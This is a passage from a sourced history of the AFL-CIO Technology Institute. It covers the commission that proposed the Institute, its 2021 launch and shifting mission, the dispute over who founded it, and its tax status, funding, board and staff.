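# The founding and early history of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute

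## The 2017–2019 commission that proposed a technology institute

The AFL-CIO Technology Institute is a nonprofit that works to give American workers and their unions a say in how technology is developed and used on the job. The American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations (AFL-CIO), the largest federation of unions in the United States, launched it in January 2021. The federation's Commission on the Future of Work and Unions, a panel of union leaders, had proposed the institute. A convention created the commission in October 2017, and the commission issued its report in September 2019. Liz Shuler, then the federation's secretary-treasurer and later its president, was a leading sponsor of the institute.

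### The federation and its member unions

The AFL-CIO formed in 1955, when the AFL and the CIO merged. Workers usually join through an affiliated national or international union, such as the Mine Workers or the American Federation of Teachers. In November 2019 the AFL-CIO had 55 affiliates with 12.5 million members, according to MIT Sloan's *AFL-CIO President Richard Trumka Calls For Greater Worker Say In Technology Decisions*. The number of affiliates had risen to 65 by the 2026 convention, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*.

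Affiliates pay the federation a monthly tax on their membership, but it cannot give them orders. Its constitution, as circulated with proposed amendments in 2001, describes them as "not subordinate to" the federation and entitles each to its own autonomy and jurisdiction. The constitution does make state federations and local labour councils subordinate bodies. Affiliates and their locals do most of the bargaining with employers, so a central technology office could research, advise and train, but it could not tell the Teachers or the Communications Workers what to put in a contract.

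Delegates from the unions meet in a convention, normally every four years, to set broad policy and elect the officers. An Executive Council governs between conventions. According to an undated AFL-CIO account of its structure, the Council consists of three executive officers and 55 vice presidents. The president is the chief executive and presides over the Council, and the secretary-treasurer is responsible for the federation's finances. In 2017 the three executive officers were President Richard Trumka, of the Mine Workers, Secretary-Treasurer Shuler, of the Electrical Workers, and Executive Vice President Tefere Gebre.

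The General Board is a larger body made up of the members of the Executive Council, the head of every affiliated union, and representatives of the federation's trade departments and state bodies. It meets when the president or the Council calls it and decides the policy questions they refer to it. Under the voting rule that the AFL-CIO set out in amendment proposals of 2005, the head of each union casts as many votes as the union has members. The Commission later presented its report to this board, and so to the leaders of the unions that would have to use whatever came of it.

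### Earlier studies of changing work

The AFL-CIO had done a similar review before. In the summer of 1982, during a recession, its Executive Council appointed a Committee on the Evolution of Work to examine changes in "the labor force, occupations, industries, and technology", a charge quoted in Dissent's *Labor's "Vatican II"*. The title compares the committee's work to the council that modernised the Catholic Church in the 1960s, which suggests the committee raised high hopes.

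The committee published its first report, "The Future of Work", in August 1983, and the federation reused that phrase in the name of its new commission in 2017. The essay *Unions, Economic Power, and the State* dates the committee's final report to February 1985. That report was the AFL-CIO's *The Changing Situation of Workers and Their Unions* (1985), but the same committee put its name to another AFL-CIO report, *A Labor Perspective on the New American Workplace* (1994), subtitled "a call for partnership". Technology was therefore an old subject for the federation by 2017. The later commission proposed a standing institute to deal with it.

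### From the convention to the report

The 2017 convention met in St. Louis, with more than 1,200 delegates and other attendees on its first day, according to the AFL-CIO's *Future of Work* pages. The delegates re-elected Trumka and Shuler unanimously. On the third day, 24 October, Shuler introduced the resolution to form the Commission, promising "deep sectoral analysis and a plan of attack". The delegates passed it unanimously as Resolution 5. The AFL-CIO's summary of the day quotes a line from the resolution about new ways of building bargaining power and whether the movement itself was "effectively organized and structured to get it done", so the Commission was meant from the start to study unions as well as technology.

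Trumka chaired the Commission, with Shuler and Gebre as the other officers. Ten subcommittees each took one sector of the economy, such as health care, energy, transportation, professional work, or service and retail. The Commission covered the economy first, then work, unions, and the AFL-CIO.

The commission opened on 3 May 2018 at the federation's headquarters in Washington, meeting in public for three hours and in private for the rest of the day. *AFL-CIO launches study of state of work and of unions*, by Mark Gruenberg in the left-wing People's World, covers the public session. Shuler described a technology conference in New Orleans where all the talk was about robotics and new products. "There wasn't a single worker there," she said. Rank-and-file workers described a technology firm that had fired all its software engineers and sent their work overseas after the engineers tried to unionise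 with the Communications Workers. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, argued that lasting change would also require voting, and pointed to the West Virginia teachers who had recently struck and won raises.

Trumka's contribution came closest to the later proposal. "Society doesn't have a place to go and bargain for the benefits of technology," he said. An individual union can bargain with an employer over a machine the employer has bought, but it has no one to bargain with when a university laboratory or a software company decides what the machine will do.

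In October 2018 the Commission visited Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, a centre of research in robotics and artificial intelligence, and a partnership between the university and the federation followed. When Trumka died in August 2021, the university's president, Farnam Jahanian (2021), said in *Statement on the Passing of Rich Trumka, President of AFL-CIO* that Carnegie Mellon had worked closely with Trumka and the federation's leadership "to develop the AFL-CIO's pioneering Technology Institute". Jahanian gave no details, and a condolence statement is weak evidence of who designed the institute. According to Carnegie Mellon, its Block Center, which studies technology and society, has been a partner of the institute since its inception and has hosted union leaders on campus to learn about faculty research. In early 2024 IATSE, the union of stage and film crews, asked the Block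 Center for a team of faculty to study how artificial intelligence would affect its members' jobs.

The federation had planned for the Commission to report to the Executive Council in February 2019 and to the General Board around May. The General Board received the report on 13 September 2019, about four months later than planned.

### The case for acting early

The Commission began its argument with the origins of technology. Public money pays for much of the underlying research, and managers choose which products to develop, which to buy and how to use them. People could make these decisions differently. A hospital, for example, can use the same scheduling software to spare nurses back-to-back shifts or to cut staffing to the minimum. If the effects of technology depend on such choices, it matters a great deal who takes part in them.

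Timing also matters because once a company has bought a system, trained its managers on it and rearranged the work around it, a union has little left to negotiate except compensation. Speakers at the May 2018 opening called this "acquiescence bargaining," in which the union accepts the new technology in exchange for something in pay or benefits. *AFL-CIO Views the Future of Work*, an article in the socialist monthly Washington Socialist, reports that one speaker thought the practice was losing its relevance. The article contrasts American unions with Norwegian ones, which have negotiated changes to new technology so that workers can communicate better with each other.

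To bargain that early, a union needs enough power to make the employer listen and enough technical knowledge to ask for something specific. An employer can ignore a well-informed union that has no leverage, and a strong union that does not understand the system will probably bargain over the wrong feature or notice the problem only after the contract is signed. The Commission emphasized bargaining power most, and therefore recruiting far more members. It proposed the institute to address the shortage of expertise, since few affiliates could afford their own specialists in machine learning and a shared body could serve them all.

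Trumka summarized the argument at MIT two months after the report came out. "At its core, I believe the future of work debate is about voice," he said, and asked who has a say in developing and deploying technology and who decides how to distribute the gains.

The Commission was concerned about job loss, the most familiar harm, but also about surveillance and management by algorithm. Surveillance is the use of cameras, sensors and software to track what workers do. In management by algorithm, software takes over a supervisor's decisions about schedules, pace, discipline or pay. Both can harm workers even when no jobs are lost, for example in a warehouse that keeps all its workers but uses software to supervise them.

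The Commission acknowledged that nobody knows how many jobs will disappear. Some of its own speakers had been less cautious. At the opening, Marc Perrone, president of the Food and Commercial Workers, cited an Obama administration study as predicting that automation could push unemployment as high as 47 percent by 2030, and Trumka warned of mass unrest, with the rise of Hitler as a precedent. Perrone was probably referring to a White House report of December 2016, which relayed estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two. If so, he took the top of a very wide range and treated a share of threatened jobs as an unemployment rate, even though people who lose a job often find another. The Commission was right to leave the question open, and its case for an institute does not depend on the higher number.

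### The proposal and its gaps

The Commission gave the proposed institute seven tasks. For the seventh, it could point to existing software for union organisers called Action Builder.

Organisers have traditionally tracked campaigns on wall charts, marking who works where, who has talked to whom and how firmly each person supports the union. Action Builder moves this onto phones and computers. AFT, the teachers' union, describes it to its staff as a database for tracking workplace conversations, in which organisers can assign tasks to activists and adapt the layout to the structure of their campaign. Partner organisations pay part of the development costs and in return help decide what gets built. They review users' ideas, approve additions to the development calendar, look over designs and test features before release. Action Network, which credits the AFL-CIO with helping to develop and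 refine this process, calls the principle "shared ownership". It gives unions, on a small scale, the early say over design that the Commission wanted workers to have over their employers' systems, although this is a much easier case because the unions are the customers.

The Commission did not settle the institute's budget, start date, legal form or staffing, leaving nearly all of the practical design to the federation's officers. This is not very surprising in a report to the General Board, since the heads of self-governing unions could agree on the need for shared expertise well before they agreed on who would pay for it. The institute launched sixteen months after the report, and SAG-AFTRA (2021), the performers' union, still described the launch as "recent" on 19 February 2021.

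The Commission also made many recommendations besides the institute. It proposed an advisory task force that would use the best available data and experiments to find out what working people want from unions. It called for several unions to organise together across whole sectors and for a common public narrative about union membership. The service and retail subcommittee discussed the "leisure dividend", the idea that if new technology makes workers more productive, they could work fewer hours for the same pay. The subcommittee proposed campaigns for four-day weeks, paid time off and a right to disconnect from digital work.

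In December 2019 the AFL-CIO attached the report to written testimony for the U.S. House of Representatives. It introduced the report after describing the apprenticeship work of the Working for America Institute, the federation's older job-training nonprofit.

### How outsiders received it

Employment lawyers who represent employers read the report as a warning. In *Labor Unions are Increasingly Focused on the Future of Work*, which Mondaq (2019) carried on 20 November, the law firm Seyfarth Shaw told its clients that the Commission had made "a number of sweeping assertions". The quotations it chose support this. One calls the union movement "the last line of defense standing in the way of total corporate control", a slogan that no evidence could prove or disprove. But the complaint applies more to the report's rhetoric than to its treatment of technology, where the Commission declined to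 forecast job losses.

Seyfarth Shaw also blurred the distinction between the Commission's call for unions to coordinate by sector and sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry. It named the Service Employees International Union, which was outside the AFL-CIO in 2019, as the force behind sectoral bargaining. The lawyers did not mention the technology institute, although companies installing software would probably want to know about a body that taught unions to question it before installation.

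The writers on the left were responding only to the opening session, sixteen months before the report. Gruenberg largely relayed the speakers' alarm, including the 47 percent. The *Washington Socialist* was more sceptical about job loss. It recalled that Americans had left farming in huge numbers before the 1850s without mass unemployment, but cautioned that the change might be harder this time. It worried more about Taylorism, the early twentieth-century system in which engineers break a job into prescribed motions and workers carry them out, and argued that Amazon had updated it by letting automation "run" its workers. That criticism has held up well, since management by algorithm is one of the finished report's main concerns. The article also said American unions were too weak to match what European unions had negotiated. An institute could supply some of the knowledge unions lacked, but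 it could do much less to strengthen them.

Seyfarth Shaw advised non-union companies to set up their own ways of giving workers more of a voice, so that workers would not turn to unions for one, and to train managers to spot signs of organising. The lawyers and Trumka had similar views on the value of voice, but the lawyers wanted it offered on terms the employers set, while the Commission wanted workers to have the power to insist on it.

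## The launch in January 2021, its sponsors and the stated mission

### Sixteen months from report to launch

Two months after the General Board received the Commission's report, Trumka was asking universities for help with the proposed institute. On 20 November 2019 he told an audience at the MIT Sloan School of Management that the AFL-CIO wanted the institute to connect unions with the technology expertise at places like MIT, and that his visit was part of the process of setting it up. MIT Sloan quoted him as saying that unions needed the "knowledge and capacity" to take part in innovation. Shuler joined him afterwards for questions.

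Trumka also had an argument for employers, which Baskin reported in *AFL-CIO president*. Trumka said manufacturers had often designed mining machines without thinking about the operator, so the levers did different things on different machines, which led to accidents and hurt productivity. A miner could have warned the designers before they built anything, and Trumka thought companies lost this kind of knowledge when they excluded workers from the design process.

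In January 2020 the AFL-CIO and SAG-AFTRA held their second annual Labor Innovation & Technology Summit at the Consumer Electronics Show, a large trade fair in Las Vegas. According to Workplace Fairness' *A Future That Works for Workers*, Shuler led it with Gabrielle Carteris, president of SAG-AFTRA, and D. Taylor, president of the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE. SAG-AFTRA (2020) recorded an interview with Shuler there on how unions can help workers adapt to technology. The first summit presumably took place in early 2019, before the Commission had reported, so Shuler was already running the sort of meeting an institute might hold. The Institute later took on an event of nearly the same name. AFL-CIO Technology Institute's *Executive Director*, an undated job notice, lists an annual Labor Innovation and Technology conference among the director's duties.

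The proposal also drew interest from Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, who was campaigning on automation and a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult. On his campaign website, Yang2020, he promised to support union expertise in automation, with the AFL-CIO's "proposed Technology Institute as a model". He wanted unions to share contract language. He cited a General Mills plant in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where workers had won a guarantee of notice if managers tried to outsource their jobs, and he thought other unions would need similar clauses on automation. Yang did not say how much he would spend on the idea, although he promised $4 billion a year for apprenticeships and vocational programmes. He left the race in February 2020.

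Then the pandemic took over the federation's public agenda. The *Speeches* page on the AFL-CIO's website lists 18 speeches between 21 April and 5 November 2020, with titles about unemployment, reopening workplaces, racial justice and the election of Joe Biden. None of the titles mentions technology or the institute, but they are weak evidence of what the officers were doing in private, since setting up a nonprofit does not require speeches. The pandemic also strained the federation's finances, which were Shuler's responsibility, and her official AFL-CIO biography lists it among the fiscal crises she managed. It probably explains some of the delay, but the Commission had left the budget, legal form and staffing open, and settling those would have taken time anyway.

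Meanwhile the AFL-CIO was building ties with employees of technology companies. In April 2020 Trumka was a featured speaker at an online conference of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a group that had organised a walkout over climate policy. By October the federation had helped Amazon employees organise, according to Fortune's *Amazon’s activist employees are sowing the seeds of unionization* (2020).

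News of the launch came on 14 January 2021, six days before Biden took office. Campbell (2021), in *AFL-CIO Launches Tech Unit To Navigate Changing Workplace*, a report for the legal news service Law360, described an initiative to give workers more say in how automation and artificial intelligence affect their jobs. On 19 February Shuler gave a presentation on technological change for SAG-AFTRA. In its notice of the event, SAG-AFTRA called the Institute "one cornerstone" of a united effort by the labour movement to lead on the future of work in the private and public sectors. It contrasted a future in which technology worsens jobs and inequality and silences workers with one in which it brings "good jobs and new worker power".

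### The Amazon vote in Bessemer

From 8 February, between the launch and Shuler's presentation, more than 5,800 workers at an Amazon warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, could vote on joining the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union. A yes vote would have made it the first unionised Amazon warehouse in the United States. Mashable's *As Amazon Union Vote Starts, AFL-CIO's Tech Think Tank Considers Future* linked the election to the new Institute. The AFL-CIO was advising the union on its campaign, and the Institute was "partly meant" to help workers at companies like Amazon organise. "Now it's our turn to be a disruptor," Shuler said.

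Amazon uses software to direct and measure much of the work in its warehouses, so a union that understood the software could offer those workers something specific. But the Institute can hardly have affected the campaign, because it was only a few weeks old and the campaign relied on older methods. Stuart Appelbaum, the union's president, said supporters had knocked on every door in Bessemer, according to New Labor Forum's *It'll Take a Movement* (2021). The AFL-CIO commissioned a poll in which 77 percent of Americans supported the workers' drive.

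The workers rejected the union by more than two to one, according to results announced on 9 April 2021. Trumka said it "really shouldn't be this hard to form a union" (Fortune, 2021). Amazon denied intimidating anyone and said its employees had made their own choice. In November a regional director of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs union elections, ordered a new vote.

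The poll had measured sympathy across the country, but only workers at the Bessemer warehouse could vote. They had neither a union nor an employer willing to talk to them, and expertise in technology is most useful to workers who have at least one of these.

### How the mission changed

The Institute and the AFL-CIO have worded the mission differently over the years, but they have repeatedly said that workers should have a say in technology and the public policy behind it, and that the gains should reach people widely. In an early tax return, as reproduced by the nonprofit-data website Siviq, the Institute gave its mission as research and education on "the role of worker voice in the innovation economy" and making sure that the benefits of technology are "broadly shared". The AFL-CIO used the latter phrase again in a 2025 press release. Its current web page, *Technology Institute*, gives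 the goal as "widespread prosperity".

The current page also includes the phrase "knowledge, expertise, and interests" to describe what workers bring, where the tax return had "worker voice". In a letter published in early 2025, Shuler likewise described workers as experts in the design and deployment of technology, because they are the end users of most of it. Workers can claim a voice simply because a decision affects them, but their expertise gives an engineer or a manager a practical reason to listen. The argument from expertise is probably easier to make to a university or a company, and Trumka had already made it with his example of mining machines.

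#### Public research money

By 2023 public research funding was prominent in the Institute's mission. Its job notice from August, *Policy Advisor on Industrial and Tech Policy* (2023), described the Institute's purpose as bringing "the voices of working people and unions" into technology development and innovation policy. The mission included ensuring that public investment in research and development benefits workers and communities fairly. The adviser's subjects could include regional innovation, digital trade and the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing and supports scientific research. The emphasis on public investment reflected the Commission's point that taxpayers fund much of the research behind new technology, at a time when Congress had just made a great deal of new money available.

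A month later, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute's *Foundation Relations Manager* (2023) worded the mission slightly differently. The August wording included creating "policies and practices" and building strategies across several sectors, but the September wording mentioned only policy. The difference matters in principle, because unions bargain over practices, but little should be read into it here. The September notice also gives the advertised job two different titles, so it doesn't seem to have been edited very closely.

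#### Organising technology workers

The mission statements in both job notices and on the current web page do not mention the help for technology workers that Mashable described. The evidence that it was ever a formal aim is weak, since the phrase "partly meant" was Mashable's, not a quotation from Shuler. The closest item on the Commission's list was the seventh task, for which the Commission had pointed to Action Builder, but organisers can use such software for campaigns in any industry.

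The AFL-CIO remained interested in organising the technology industry. *U.S. labor movement's next frontier is the tech industry, AFL-CIO's Shuler says* (Bose, 2021), a Reuters report, covered Shuler's description of the industry in those terms in December 2021. The federation's affiliates, which recruit their own members, were running the campaigns. The Communications Workers, for example, had organised employees at the software startup Glitch and formed a union at Google's parent company, Alphabet, although the Alphabet union had no collective bargaining rights.

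Organising came up again in a 2024 email from the AFL-CIO to its supporters. The federation credited itself and the Institute with a December 2023 partnership with Microsoft that included a neutrality framework for workers who wanted to join AFL-CIO unions.

#### A think tank for different audiences

Mashable called the Institute a think tank within weeks of the launch, and the AFL-CIO later adopted the term. In an email to supporters in the autumn of 2023, the AFL-CIO described it as "the labor movement's think tank" and said that it "goes head to head with the Big Tech titans" and their lobbyists every day. Shuler's 2025 letter, written for readers interested in science policy, is much milder in tone and describes the Institute as a "hub for partnerships" that works with businesses, universities and governments as well as unions.

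Both descriptions can be true, since unions often fight an employer on one issue and cooperate on another. The email was also campaign material, and the Microsoft partnership followed within a couple of months. The letter is probably the better guide to how the Institute meant to work with outside organisations.

#### Artificial intelligence

Campbell's report of the launch shows that artificial intelligence was part of the Institute's purpose from the start, but the emphasis on it grew. Neither of the 2023 job notices mentions it. On 29 August 2023, while Hollywood's writers and actors were both on strike, Shuler called on unions to lead the effort to stop AI from eliminating jobs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says* (2023). The AFL-CIO's autumn email, sent in the week of Biden's executive order on AI, was almost entirely about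 AI. In the 2024 email, the federation said the Institute's job was to help solve problems such as biased algorithms, threats to workers' privacy and the need for retraining.

The later notice for an executive director also gives AI a prominent place. It adds a claim missing from the 2023 notices, that involving workers helps maintain "American leadership in innovation". Shuler made a similar argument about national competitiveness in the 2025 letter. The notice describes the Institute's purpose as supporting workers as they "navigate technology-driven change", which sounds more like helping them cope with technology than giving them a say in choosing it. But a few sentences later it says workers can help design and deploy new technologies, so the Institute had not given up the Commission's larger ambition.

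The current web page refers to technological innovation in general and does not mention AI. That wording is broad enough to include older concerns, such as warehouse robots and scheduling software, and whatever comes after AI.

### Who founded the Institute

In its 2025 press release, the AFL-CIO wrote that "President Liz Shuler created" the Institute in 2021. Shuler had written earlier in 2025 that the federation's study of technology "led me to create" the Institute, in a letter that was one of the responses collected in Issues in Science and Technology's *Workers and Technology*.

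Trumka was president of the federation when the Institute launched and remained so until his death on 5 August 2021. The Executive Council elected Shuler to succeed him on 20 August, making her the first woman to lead the federation, and Biden called that day to promise that his government would work closely with it, according to Fox Business' *Liz Shuler*. Delegates elected her by acclamation on 12 June 2022, at a convention postponed from 2021. People often use someone's current title when describing their earlier work, but here it could lead readers to think that the Institute was a project of Shuler's presidency.

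Trumka has a strong claim to some of the credit because he chaired the Commission, announced the plan at MIT and led the federation when the Institute launched. The tribute from Jahanian at Carnegie Mellon supports Trumka's role but doesn't rule out Shuler's, since it also mentioned his "leadership team", which would have included her as the federation's second-ranking officer.

There is good evidence that Shuler was deeply involved before she became president. She introduced the resolution that created the Commission and co-led the summit in Las Vegas. *Elizabeth Shuler*, a biography from her time as secretary-treasurer, already credits her with leading the AFL-CIO's initiatives on the future of work. She also spoke publicly for the Institute in the weeks after the launch. Her views changed little over the years. She argued that workers "can tell you what will and won't work when automating"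 in an undated interview she gave while still secretary-treasurer, excerpted in Politico's *AFL-CIO Secretary-Treasurer Shuler Talks Tech and Jobs*, and she made much the same point in the 2025 letter.

She kept up the theme as president. The AFL-CIO lists a speech of 13 October 2021 in which she told the metal trades unions that workers needed a voice in the innovation process. Two weeks earlier, she had told the union that lost the Amazon election in Bessemer that the vote was "just the beginning". These speeches show that she remained committed to the cause, but they are not evidence of who founded the Institute.

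It remains unclear who made the final decision to create the Institute, who settled its design and who found its first funding. Shuler's detailed official biography does not say that she founded it. In its 2023 job notices, the Institute named no individual founder and called its creation a core recommendation of the Commission. *AFL-CIO Tech Institute*, a Civic Tech Field Guide directory entry updated in July 2026, lists only the AFL-CIO as the founder.

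It is probably most accurate to say that the federation founded the Institute under Trumka's presidency, on the recommendation of a commission he chaired, and that Shuler was its most visible advocate. Her claim to have created it is understandable, because she had worked on the subject since at least 2017, but it leaves out too many other people. In her March 2026 statement, *The Workers First AI Summit*, she used the plural, writing of "our Commission" and "our Tech Institute".

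## Legal form, money, staff and place within the federation

### From announcement to separate nonprofit

The AFL-CIO announced the Institute in January 2021 but probably took about six more months to make it a separate organisation. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, dates the federation's press release to 11 January. The Institute's first Form 990, the yearly return that US nonprofits file, covers July 2021 to June 2022. The Institute gave 2021 as its year of formation in that return, which Siviq reproduces, and reported opening assets of zero.

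The exact date of incorporation is unclear. The Institute listed Trumka as a deceased president, so the corporation presumably existed before his death that August. The start date of 1 July is weaker evidence, because the AFL-CIO's accounting year also begins that day. Before that summer the Institute was most likely a programme inside the federation, with a director, Amanda Ballantyne, but no accounts of its own.

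Holdings' *Afl-Cio Technology Institute*, a profile based on official records, dates the Institute's tax-exemption ruling to April 2024, yet the Institute had filed as a 501(c)(3) from its first return. Both can be right, because a new charity may file returns while its application is pending, and the tax authorities can backdate their approval to the day it was formed. The AFL-CIO's return for the year to June 2023, available from the nonprofit-data service Candid, labels the Institute a 501(c)(5), the category for unions. This is almost certainly a clerical error, since the return gives a diabetes charity the same label.

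### What the tax status allows

Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) from their taxable income, and foundations can easily support one. But a 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose candidates for public office, and it may lobby for or against laws only within limits. Under the spending test that the Institute uses, a charity of its size may spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of its first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest. For the year to June 2024, the Institute's limit was $281,677 and it spent $34,886, according to its return on Siviq.

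The AFL-CIO is a 501(c)(5) and works under looser rules than a charity. In its return for the year to June 2022 (Candid, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*), the federation reported that it had "advocated for particular candidates". A separate charity lets a foundation pay for research on workplace technology without funding the federation's election work.

The Institute describes itself as independent, non-partisan and affiliated with the AFL-CIO. It reported no campaign activity in either return, so "non-partisan" is accurate in the legal sense, but "independent" is harder to defend.

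### Who controls it

The Institute's board has three voting members. In the year to June 2024 they were Liz Shuler as president, Fred Redmond as treasurer and Ballantyne as executive director. Shuler and Redmond are also the federation's president and secretary-treasurer, so together they could outvote Ballantyne.

In that year's return the Institute counted none of the three as independent. The official definition excludes anyone who draws a salary from the organisation or a related one. In its first return the Institute had counted two members as independent. This was probably a mistake, because the AFL-CIO was already paying Shuler and Redmond.

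The Institute gives the federation's headquarters as its address. The AFL-CIO provided office space worth $30,000 in the first year, and $294,770 in office space, staff and legal costs a year later. In its first return, the Institute answered "no" when asked whether it shared facilities or paid employees with a related organisation. That answer is hard to reconcile with the free office, or with a full-time director on the federation's payroll.

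The Institute's work was also closely connected to the federation's. When the Institute advertised for a policy adviser in August 2023, the duties included explaining policy positions to the AFL-CIO's officers, affiliates and local bodies. *Building the Movement to Meet the Moment* (2022), the AFL-CIO's review of the year, includes a chapter on the Institute alongside those on the federation's own departments and programmes.

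InfluenceWatch calls the Institute an "in-house think tank". The website is hostile to unions, but the phrase fairly describes the board and the payroll. The Institute does have its own accounts, employees and donors, and by June 2024 it had an audit and a conflict-of-interest policy, both of which it lacked in its first year. It is better run as a result, but its board still could not defy the federation.

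### Income and spending

In two years, the Institute's income grew sevenfold and its spending twelvefold. The table combines its own tax returns with the cash grants that the AFL-CIO reported. The employee count for 2023 comes from Cause IQ's *AFL-CIO Technology Institute*, another profile based on tax records.

| Year to June | Income | Spending | Cash from AFL-CIO | AFL-CIO share of income | Employees |
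|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | $895,804 | $218,266 | $895,804 | 100% | 2 |
| 2023 | $3,572,196 | $1,256,215 | $1,600,000 | 45% | 5 |
| 2024 | $6,281,798 | $2,670,935 | $1,675,000 | 27% | 14 |

The AFL-CIO supplied all of the first year's income. The Institute spent $212,972 on its programmes, mostly on staff and a consultant, and kept more than three-quarters of the money for later. The reported spending understates what the Institute cost because it omits Ballantyne's pay and benefits from the federation, which came to $230,639, more than the Institute's entire spending.

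In its second year the Institute received $1.85 million in gifts beyond the AFL-CIO's cash grant. It gave away $250,000, including research grants of $50,000 each to UNITE HERE, SAG-AFTRA and an Illinois branch of the American Federation of Teachers.

The third year's funding is the hardest to trace. The Institute attributed $5.34 million of its gifts to related organisations, but the AFL-CIO's return on Candid lists a cash grant of only $1.675 million. The other $3.66 million may be foundation money that came through the Working for America Institute, the federation's job-training nonprofit. If so, that nonprofit passed on about twice as much to the Institute as its own total spending the year before. Pledges for later years could account for some of the gap.

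#### Foundation grants

The Ford Foundation is the only foundation that can be identified with confidence as a funder. InfluenceWatch, citing Ford's grants database, reports a $250,000 grant in July 2022 to the Working for America Institute as core support for the Technology Institute. Cause IQ's *AFL-CIO Working for America Institute* lists a matching amount. InfluenceWatch's report is credible despite the site's politics, because Ford funded the Technology Institute in the same way the next year. In September 2023 it approved $500,000 for the Technology Institute's research, meetings and strategy, with the older Working for America Institute again the formal recipient.

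By September 2025 the Ford Foundation was funding the Technology Institute directly, with a grant of $250,000. Ford has not explained why it previously gave through another charity, but the change is consistent with the Institute's tax-exemption ruling of April 2024. Until then, a cautious foundation had good reason to use a charity whose exemption was decades old.

The Institute reported $5.76 million in gifts through June 2024, not counting the AFL-CIO's cash grants. Ford's first two grants made up only about 13 percent of that. The public copies of the Institute's tax returns omit donors' names, so the share from foundations is unknown. Foundations can't have provided much more than half of the second year's income, because the AFL-CIO gave 45 percent.

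The federation's cash made up 42 percent of the gifts over the three years, but grant databases can make it look as if the federation paid for almost everything. Grantable's *Afl-cio Technology Institute* lists four funders, with the AFL-CIO at $4.17 million and three unions giving between $7,000 and $20,000 each. It omits Ford's early grants because they went to the other nonprofit.

The Institute still relied on a few large donors. A charity of its type must normally get a third of its support from the public, government or other public charities, and only a small part of each large donor's gifts counts toward that third. Charities that fall short but exceed 10 percent can qualify under a more demanding test. By June 2024, about 15 percent of the Institute's support counted. This was not a breach, since new charities have five years before the test applies.

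#### Size beside the federation

In the year to June 2024, the AFL-CIO spent $120.3 million and the Institute spent $2.67 million, or 2.2 percent as much. The federation's cash grant to the Institute was 1.4 percent of the AFL-CIO's spending.

The Institute took up a small part of the AFL-CIO's budget but ranked high among the organisations the federation supported. In the year to June 2023 the federation gave it $1.6 million, the second-largest cash grant it made to any US organisation. The largest, $7.5 million, went to Working America, the federation's group for people without a union at work.

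The Institute was also saving money. Its net assets reached $6.6 million in June 2024, equal to about two and a half years of spending at that year's rate. But much of this was not available for general use, because donors had restricted $3.95 million and a related organisation owed the Institute $2.12 million under a cost-sharing agreement.

### The Working for America Institute

The AFL-CIO founded the Working for America Institute in 1969 as the Human Resources Development Institute. According to Charity Navigator's *The Afl-Cio Working for America Institute*, its mission includes worker education and partnerships between unions and managers on training and apprenticeship. Its best-known programme is for industrial manufacturing technicians, who train for 3,000 hours over 18 months to set up, run and monitor production equipment.

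Federal money has paid for much of the Working for America Institute's work. InfluenceWatch reports that the Department of Labor awarded the nonprofit $6 million in March 2020. In June 2026, the institute announced $3 million from Ascendium Education Group to expand union-led apprenticeships (Working for America Institute, 2026).

The older nonprofit helps workers gain skills for particular jobs, while the Technology Institute deals with the technology that changes those jobs. If a hospital installed new software, the older nonprofit might train the staff and the institute might help the union question what the software does.

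In practice the boundary was less clear at first. In its first return, the Technology Institute listed training, apprenticeship and bargaining with individual firms as part of its work. By the year to June 2024, it listed only research, public education and advocacy. The two may have agreed on a clearer split, or the description may simply have been edited down.

The Technology Institute and the Working for America Institute shared leaders throughout. ProPublica's *The Afl Cio Working For America Institute* lists Shuler, Redmond and Ballantyne as officers of the latter in the year to June 2023. Cause IQ names Christie Bieber as its finance director, and she also received applications for the Technology Institute's policy job. By then the Technology Institute had more than twice the older institute's income but still spent less.

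The Technology Institute's sharing arrangement with the older Working for America Institute carried some risk, because that nonprofit formally received Ford money meant for the Technology Institute. For the year to June 2024, auditors found a "significant deficiency" in the Working for America Institute's internal controls, which is less serious than a material weakness. The finding did not concern the Technology Institute's own accounts.

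### The staff and their directors

Ballantyne became director in January 2021. She had previously led the Main Street Alliance, a left-of-centre network of small businesses, and had more than two decades of organising experience. That background probably helped with the job's external work, which came to include giving evidence to the Senate and serving on the national AI advisory committee.

In July 2022 Ballantyne also took charge of the Working for America Institute, where Brad Markell had been executive director. The Technology Institute's return for the year to June 2024 lists her as working 20 hours a week there and 20 at a related organisation, and the Technology Institute still paid none of her salary.

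Elizabeth Weiss, a deputy director, had the same split, and her pay came in two nearly equal parts of about $67,700 each. She had worked for the Department of Labor under Barack Obama and for a labour committee of the District of Columbia Council. InfluenceWatch calls her executive director of the Working for America Institute from January 2023, a title that may be separate from her post at the Technology Institute.

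Arohi Pathak, the other deputy director, worked full-time for the Technology Institute and received $107,308 in salary and $69,546 in benefits and other compensation. The return lists only directors and highly paid staff, so it omits colleagues such as Crystal Weise. Its count of 14 employees includes everyone who worked there for any part of 2023.

The Institute advertised jobs in 2023, including one for a policy adviser with at least five years' relevant experience. The adviser would earn $85,000 to $95,000 and report to a policy and research director. The duties included writing testimony and comments on proposed regulations, and turning technical subjects into material unions could use.

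A month later the AFL-CIO Technology Institute advertised for a foundation relations manager at $90,000 to $100,000, with two remote days a week. The slightly higher pay suggests it took fundraising seriously. But it recorded only $23,003 in fundraising wages for the year to June 2024, so the manager either started late or spent much of the time on other work.

Ed Wytkind served as interim director in 2025. Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board, became Ballantyne's permanent successor in February 2026.

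## The first programmes, 2021–2023, measured against the commission's list

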